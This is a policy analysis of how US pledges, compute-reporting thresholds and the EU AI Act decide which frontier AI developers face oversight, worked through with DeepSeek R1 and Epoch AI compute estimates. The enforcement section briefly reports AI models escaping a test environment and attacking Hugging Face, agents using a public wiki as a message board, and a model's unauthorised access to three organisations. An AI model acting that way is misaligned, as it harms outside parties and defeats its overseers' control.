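Finally, company heads make these pledges personally and in public, so journalists, employees and investors can ask Zuckerberg in January whether Meta has hired its auditor. Breaking a public promise can also, in principle, count as a deceptive practice under US consumer law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

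The record of the 2023 pledge suggests this pressure has limited effect. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on how well their public conduct matched their commitments. OpenAI did best, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so some may have had better security than they described, but outsiders can hardly hold a chief executive to a promise they can't check.

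Another major reason the companies agreed so quickly is that they gave up little. A one-page pledge with no penalties is easier to agree on in a week, especially if one of the signatories writes it. A law that named the same six companies and fined them for failing an audit would probably have met much more resistance. The speed is therefore a stronger argument for using a pledge as a stopgap than for naming companies in a statute.

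### Lists that can grow

An obvious fix is to let new companies join existing pledges. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Signatories promised to publish a framework defining when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

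The next table checks the three pledges against the ten developers that had a model as capable as GPT-5 by August 2026.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (then called Zhipu) | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines | No | No | No |

The Seoul commitments covered six of the ten developers, more than either White House list. The signatories included a Chinese developer, Zhipu, and xAI, which signed more than two years before it joined the accord. None of the four companies that later accepted the invitation to join is among the ten. Inflection also signed in Seoul, two months after losing most of its staff. By March 2025, the evaluator METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, but not from Zhipu.

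Companies that don't want obligations won't volunteer for them, so a stronger fix is to let an official add companies without their consent. The American law on TikTok, from April 2024, is a precedent. It names TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, and lets the president add other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary if he finds that they significantly threaten national security. He must first give public notice and report to Congress. TikTok objected that the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named party without trial, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in December 2024.

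A similar law for AI could start by requiring audits of a few named developers and specify events that would add others to the list. Suppose legislators first picked eleven companies for their large research budgets: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Baidu, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. That list would include six of the ten developers in the table but miss DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines and Z.ai. Three kinds of event might then add a missing company.

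| Event that adds a company | When it takes effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller developer's model shows dangerous capabilities | Possibly before release | Someone has to test the model |
| A developer releases a capable open-weight model | On release | Anyone may already have a copy |
| Someone documents serious misuse | After the harm | The duty arrives too late for that model |

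Covering developers that release open weights would probably have added DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have all published models for download. An audit after release could help them improve their next model, but they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. They are Chinese companies and might also refuse the audit, so the law would need some leverage over them, such as the power to restrict their access to American customers.

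Only a capability test could add a new company to the list before its model does harm. Unlisted companies have no duty to provide the information this test needs, so they would at least have to be required to tell the government when they are training a model that might qualify. Officials would also need a standard for "dangerous" that could withstand a challenge from a company that objected to being added, and naming companies was meant to avoid the problem of drafting such a standard.

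## Compute reporting under the 2023 US executive order

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used a compute threshold instead of a list of named companies. It directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from any company that was training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold. This included companies that officials had never heard of and so could not have added to a list.

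### What companies had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order set measurable conditions that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own (Federal Register, 2023).

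| What triggers a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than chatbots, and some could help design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general threshold.

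A cluster that just met the reporting threshold for clusters could perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold for models, in a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Officials would therefore have learned who could train such a model as well as who intended to.

Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

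This part of the order did not require companies to get approval, so under it a company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

### The quarterly rule and the revocation

Commerce began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The first round of reports therefore depended on officials already knowing which companies to ask.

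Under the department's proposed permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, anyone planning to cross a threshold within six months would have had to notify Commerce by email each quarter, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the country, so a university or a laboratory without revenue would have had the same duty as Google.

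The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Dropping that condition would have stopped a company from avoiding a report by spreading one cluster over several sites.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all or virtually all models in use fell below the 10^26 figure. It expected the companies newly required to report to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

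The reporting rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*). President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because Biden had created it by executive order. Trump's own 2026 order on advanced models, No. 14409, relies on voluntary oversight.

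### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

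Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, this gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and the formula needs the smaller, "active" number. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

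6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Llama's total is almost four times the EU AI Act's figure of 10^25 and 38% of the American threshold. DeepSeek-V3's total is a third of the EU figure and about 3% of the American threshold. Neither developer would have had to report its model under the order.

Mistakenly using all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters to estimate its training compute would give 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation would halve any estimate, but Commerce's proposal counts them as two.

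Hardware records can be used to check the formula's result. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run, on Nvidia H800 chips that can each perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, they would have performed about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The formula gives a third of that, which is plausible because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. An inspector with access to a developer's records could make the same comparison to judge whether a reported figure is credible.

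### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order. R1 is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months earlier. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. Anyone could download R1's weights for free. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

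Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, the model underneath R1. The figure assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and the company said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and had access to around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. American models were also cheaper to train than many people assumed. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek therefore saved money on a single training run, but much less than headlines suggested, and a company still needed a great deal of money before it could make that run.

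Compute thresholds also exclude the earlier research, because they count only the operations that go into a model. Epoch AI estimates R1 at 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The next table compares R1 with other models, using Epoch AI's data from summer 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Capabilities Index | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 (xAI) | December 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 131 | No |
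| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 | No |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 | No |

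R1 used roughly a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but the three models' scores were too close to rank. The order would have required OpenAI and xAI to report their models, but would not have required a developer to report R1.

The proposed rule would not have applied to DeepSeek because it is Chinese, but an American startup that had done the same work would have escaped it too. The startup would probably also have been below the cluster threshold, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which had about 2% of the capacity needed to reach it.

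The compute figures for closed models are rough. Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates, such as R1's, to be right within a factor of three and its "likely" ones, such as GPT-4.5's and Grok 3's, within a factor of ten. GPT-5's estimate is "speculative" and could be off by a factor of 30. R1 would be far below 10^26 even at the top of its range, but the "yes" and "no" entries for the closed models are less certain.

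R1 was also not the best model in the world, since o1 scored three points higher, so a threshold meant only to identify the leader might reasonably miss it. But o1-mini took first place on the index in September 2024, and Epoch AI judges from its small size that it was probably below even 10^25 operations. The American threshold would therefore have missed at least one model that was briefly the best available, and perhaps a second, if the estimate for GPT-5 is right.

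### Capability from sources other than training

The case for a compute threshold depends on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as training compute increases. Several techniques now let developers build more capable models without correspondingly larger training runs.

One way to reduce training compute is to use more compute when the model answers, known as inference, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for inference can replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example with the same reduction, in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24 with enough reasoning and repeated attempts. No compute threshold that the paper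 examines attaches any duty to inference.

The compute used for a single answer would be almost impossible to notice. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so R1 needs around 7 × 10^14 operations for an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It would have to produce more than four billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did. Long reasoning requires extra compute for every answer, which makes it an expensive way to serve millions of customers but is much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to plan one attack.

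Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from grades on its attempts, turned V3 into R1. According to Epoch AI, this additional training used only about 6% as much compute as training V3. R1 scored almost seven points higher than V3, a gain equal to about half a year of progress at the frontier. Other companies have since used far more compute for this stage. xAI said it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale", meaning on the scale of the initial training on text.

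A developer can also start from what another model has already learned. Along with R1, DeepSeek published several small models made by distillation, which meant training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut training compute by a factor of up to ten.

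In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to an existing model and continues training it. The estimated compute saving over training from scratch is between 20% and 76%. At the top of that range, a developer could use just under 10^26 operations to match a model that would take 4 × 10^26 to train from scratch.

At the start of 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggested that initial training runs might stop growing, partly because developers were running short of good text. GPT-5 later seemed to support this. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's. This suggests that a company can take the lead without making the largest run. One smaller model doesn't establish that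 larger runs no longer improve models, since Grok 4 used more compute than Grok 3 and scored eight points higher.

### What to count

Because these techniques mix training of different kinds, the total depends heavily on what the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Commerce's proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it applied the threshold to a "training run" rather than to the model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 5 × 10^25 in a separate round of reinforcement learning might have argued that neither run exceeded 10^26. California's SB 53 closes this gap with a definition, quoted by the California Department of Technology, that counts the original run together with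 any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only the compute used in initial training, for three reasons. First, scaling laws describe that stage. Second, later stages usually add only about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%. Third, many companies fine-tune the same model, so its compute would have to be measured repeatedly. The second reason made sense in 2024 but doesn't hold for reinforcement learning on the scale xAI described. The third still matters for a small business that adapts a downloaded model, but a law can exempt such businesses and still count all the compute the original developer used.

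Pistillo and Villalobos propose several corrections to the count. The next table applies each one to R1.

| Technique | Proposed correction | Effect on R1 (3.5 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | None, because the extra training was about 6% |
| Reuse of another model | Allow for a saving of up to ten times | Up to 3.5 × 10^25, if DeepSeek relied on distillation |
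| Model expansion | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | None, because DeepSeek added no parameters to V3 |
| Heavy use of inference | Allow for a saving of about 100 times in training | Up to 3.5 × 10^26, if R1's reasoning is long enough to qualify |

The 15% cutoff would exclude the step that made R1 a reasoning model. Even the largest correction for distillation leaves R1's compute below the 10^26 threshold. Only the inference correction raises it above the threshold, to the same level as Grok 3, which has a similar score.

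The inference correction would be hard to use in a law. People who download a model decide for themselves how long it reasons, so the developer can't know the figure when it has to report. The correction for reuse would require regulators to find out whose model outputs a developer had trained on, which the developer may have good reason to hide. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

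*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that existing compute rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that cloud providers could verify a customer's total compute without seeing its confidential information. This works for a startup that rents its chips, but it doesn't help much with a company such as Google, which trains its models on its own hardware. An inspector would need access to that company's records.

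### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of the technical objections. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say it generally shouldn't determine which safety measures a developer must take. In their view, it should be an initial filter that tells regulators which models to examine and makes companies look into the risks. More precise tests of what a model can do should determine what happens next. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led Cohere's research laboratory, had warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked this limited role.

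Heim and Koessler's main argument for using training compute is that the alternatives come too late, since nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, cheaply and without judging how dangerous the model might be. Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold tends to exempt small companies. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they expected this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

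The executive order used compute much as they recommend. A company above the threshold only had to report information, so covering a harmless model by mistake would have meant some weeks of unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake in a licensing law could delay a product for months.

R1 is a harder case for this defence than the paper suggests. A first filter can flag many harmless models, because the next stage will clear them, but nobody will look again at a dangerous model that it misses. A reporting threshold should therefore be low. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered R1 if it had been developed in the US, but also Google's Gemma 2 27B, which used 2.1 × 10^24 operations and scored 122, below the original GPT-4. That may be acceptable for a duty that takes a few weeks a year, but 10^24 would be a bad threshold for mandatory audits.

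R1 also shows that adjustments to the threshold may not be gradual. The order let Commerce update its thresholds. Heim and Koessler give more efficient training as a reason to lower them, and evidence that models above the threshold are safe, or a growing number of small companies above it, as reasons to raise them. With a hundredth of the compute, R1 matched two models that exceeded the threshold, and it came out before either. Regulators who waited for evidence that the threshold was too high would have received it after anyone could download R1.

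### How many models are above 10^26

When Pistillo and Villalobos checked at the end of 2024, no known model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first. Epoch AI's estimates now put at least four above it:

- Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from xAI
- GPT-4.5, from OpenAI
- Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26

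Grok 4 is the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The number of models above the order's reporting threshold is almost certainly higher than the known count, because most of the leading closed models of 2026 have no published compute figure, and Epoch AI calculates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have very probably all trained models above the threshold by now.

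Estimates for the same model also disagree. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26, but its later data give a figure six times as large, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI based the earlier estimate on GPT-4.5's benchmark results. In tests on models whose compute was known, that method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also assumes that capability follows compute, so its estimates can't be used as evidence for that relationship. Brookings says in a guide to SB 53 that no current model reaches 10^26 and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim is hard to reconcile with any of Epoch AI's figures, since even GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a fifth of 10^26.

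In May 2025, Epoch AI's middle scenario projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the forecast was right, although the Commerce Department could have checked it with a quarterly report. If it was right, a threshold that covered almost no models in 2024 will come to cover many that are far behind the frontier.

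### What the order would have caught

The reporting duty would have applied to any company with a large enough model, regardless of which American company was in the lead. The order would also have covered new entrants better than either White House pledge. If Safe Superintelligence had planned a training run above 10^26 operations, it would have had to report the plan up to six months in advance, even though it had no product or revenue and had signed neither pledge.

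The threshold misses capable models trained with less compute, such as R1. It also mostly misses a leading developer based abroad, although a separate part of the order told Commerce to propose that American cloud providers report when foreigners rent their computers to train large models. For open-weight models from American companies, the government would at least have had the developer's test results, perhaps before the release. It would not have heard from anyone who later modified the model, unless they did an enormous training run of their own.

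Commerce's proposal provided unusually well for a developer's failure. It defined a company to include its legal successor, and it would have required developers to report who owned and held their model weights, so officials would have had a record to consult after a bankruptcy. But only a large training run or a large computing cluster triggered the duty to notify, so a buyer that acquired only a failed developer's weights would not have had to report it.

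## The EU AI Act: a compute line with official designation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, which is the obvious remedy for a case like DeepSeek's R1. But designation only helps if officials notice the model in time, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026.

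### How a model comes under the strictest rules

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

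The main ground for this status is that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these by comparison: they match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. The definition contains no company names or fixed scores, and it becomes more demanding as the best models improve. It is also hard to apply, so the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* lay down a procedure:

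1. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
3. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its status.
4. The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.
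5. The developer of a model designated as equivalent can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

The rebuttal in step 3 has to be based on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), so a small customer base would not be enough.

Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model. The first are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models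 that power AI agents.

The Act also counts compute more broadly than the proposed American rule, which applied its threshold to a single training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes initial training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so a developer can't get below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. R1 would still have been below it, because Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 × 10^24 operations already includes the reinforcement learning.

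On a strict reading, a developer whose model equals the best in the world must notify the Commission even if the model is below the compute threshold, because it meets the definition. But Article 51 names no benchmark or score for deciding whether a model meets the definition, so a developer that doesn't want to notify can argue that its model does not. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on the companies' own criteria.

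### Modifying someone else's model

A company that modifies another developer's model can take on a developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute for a systemic-risk model, it instead uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

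Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company modifying it would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 more to become responsible for the result. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 6% of the compute used to train V3. The same proportion for Llama would be 2.3 × 10^24 operations, well below that threshold, so another company could make a comparable improvement to Llama without taking on any duties as a developer.

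The rule does spare the many small businesses that adapt a downloaded model for their own customers.

### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. This process is slower than designating one model but much faster than amending the Act. The Commission has said it could also add further thresholds.

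The Act gives two examples of developments that might require changing the compute threshold. More efficient hardware tends to be a reason to raise it, while better algorithms tend to be a reason to lower it.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. If that trend held, it grew about fortyfold between August 2024 and December 2026, and the Commission would now have to raise the threshold to about 4 × 10^26 to keep pace. That would exclude GPT-5, which was the top-scoring model when it came out in August 2025 and which Epoch AI tentatively puts at 6.6 × 10^25. To include R1, the Commission would have to lower the threshold below 3.5 × 10^24, which would add to the more than 30 models Epoch AI had already counted above the existing threshold by June 2025.

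Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled outside experts to work on such questions. It published six of their reports, including one on compute thresholds (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect that summer, did not change this figure. It mainly postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

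A low threshold is defensible because a developer can rebut the presumption if its model is wrongly included, but nobody contests the omission of a model that should have been covered. However, the duties are heavier than those in the American order, which only required reports. Even if a 2024 model is now far behind the frontier, it is still above the 10^25 threshold, and its developer keeps these duties until it persuades the Commission to lift them.

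### Enforcement since August 2026

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

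Whether the Act covers a developer does not depend on revenue, but the size of the penalty does. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion and sells nothing, would face a maximum fine of €15 million, well under 1% of that funding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the recipients came from several regions and that the Commission did not publish their names. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so the office must have at least a working idea of which companies those are.

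Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, with allowances for trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has notified its model, successfully argued for an exception, or said nothing.

The absence of designations is weaker evidence of a problem. The companies that have led the index very probably train their main models above the threshold, so the Commission may have had little need to designate them. A better test is how quickly the Commission learns about events it didn't expect, and its early record on that is poor.

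In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

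The Commission then became more assertive. On 11 September a spokesman said that it could recall models in extreme cases. In October it confirmed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late November it had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

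Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. 虎嗅网 argues that this exclusion leaves a gap for the kind of internal model that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines take a broader view, under which the duties for a systemic-risk model apply from the start of its main training run. This view helps much less with models that a company never intends to sell than with those it plans to release.

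Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, and Uuk (2026) cites a figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in the autumn in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office does have help from the Scientific Panel, which has started meeting, from employees, who can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

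In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society and two other organisations warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. A developer of a systemic-risk model that follows neither the Code nor an official standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, under the provision reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

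The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French open-weight developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

No Chinese developer was on that first list. Of the ten companies that had matched GPT-5 by August 2026, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed in full, and xAI had signed one chapter. That is fewer than the six that signed the Seoul commitments. But signing also matters less here, because Meta, which refused, still has the same duties and only has to prove compliance in a different way.

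### The Act when the lead moves

The next table separates the automatic threshold from designation, since they fail in different places.

| Shift | Compute threshold | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Change of order among known leaders | Covers any leader's large models with no new decision | Rarely needed |
| New entrant | Covers a company with no revenue or history, if it offers a large model in the EU | Needed if the model is below the threshold |
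| Cheaper method | Misses the model | Can add it, once officials have the evidence |
| Foreign or open-weight leader | Applies wherever the developer is based, if the model is on the EU market | Can add a smaller model, but can't retrieve copies |
| Failure or absorption of a leader | Status depends on the model, so a sale doesn't remove it | The same |

DeepSeek's later model V4-Pro, from April 2026, is a good test of the middle rows. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold. The estimate's uncertainty is far larger than 3%, so only DeepSeek's own records could show which side of the threshold the model is on. V4-Pro scored 150 on the Capabilities Index, the same as GPT-5, with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute.

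The Commission may not be able to designate V4-Pro for its capabilities, despite its score. The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the best models of summer 2026 were about 12 points ahead of V4-Pro. R1 would have been a stronger candidate in January 2025, when it was only three points behind o1. Under a relative definition, a model released eight months after another with the same ability to help with a cyberattack may no longer count as advanced, though it is just as dangerous. The Commission could still designate V4-Pro for its impact, for example if enough European businesses used it.

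Officials would also need information about a model below the threshold. The Act improves on a plain list of companies here because it already requires developers of ordinary general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office. But it exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption could apply to a cheap open-weight model from a new company, the case in which officials would most need the documents. The office can still download such a model and test it without the developer's permission.

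If the Commission designated an open-weight model a month after its release, anyone could already have downloaded it. The Commission could require the developer to assess the risks and could restrict further distribution in the EU, but existing copies would remain.

A foreign developer might also avoid the EU altogether. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product there, that company counts as the model's developer. EU regulators can then enforce the developer's duties against that company, though it probably knows much less than the original developer about how the model works.

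An acquisition causes few difficulties, since a buyer that continues to offer the model should take on the developer's duties. Bankruptcy is harder because the model keeps its status after its developer closes, but if no company takes it over, nobody is left to report incidents or fix the copies that people are still running.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU already used designation in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. Under the DSA, the Commission designates services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It also designated the platforms Reddit and Roblox. All three have until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing risks to minors, elections and users' health (European Commission's *Commission designates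 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see the decision as evidence that the law can cover services that didn't exist when legislators wrote it. They argued for such a designation in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. Its search function now has 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold.

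Designation was slow even with a simple number to go on. Online services must publish their EU user figures every six months, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for the period ending in September 2025. Designation came eleven months later. For a model below the AI Act's compute threshold, the Commission would have no such figure and would itself have to assess the model's capabilities.

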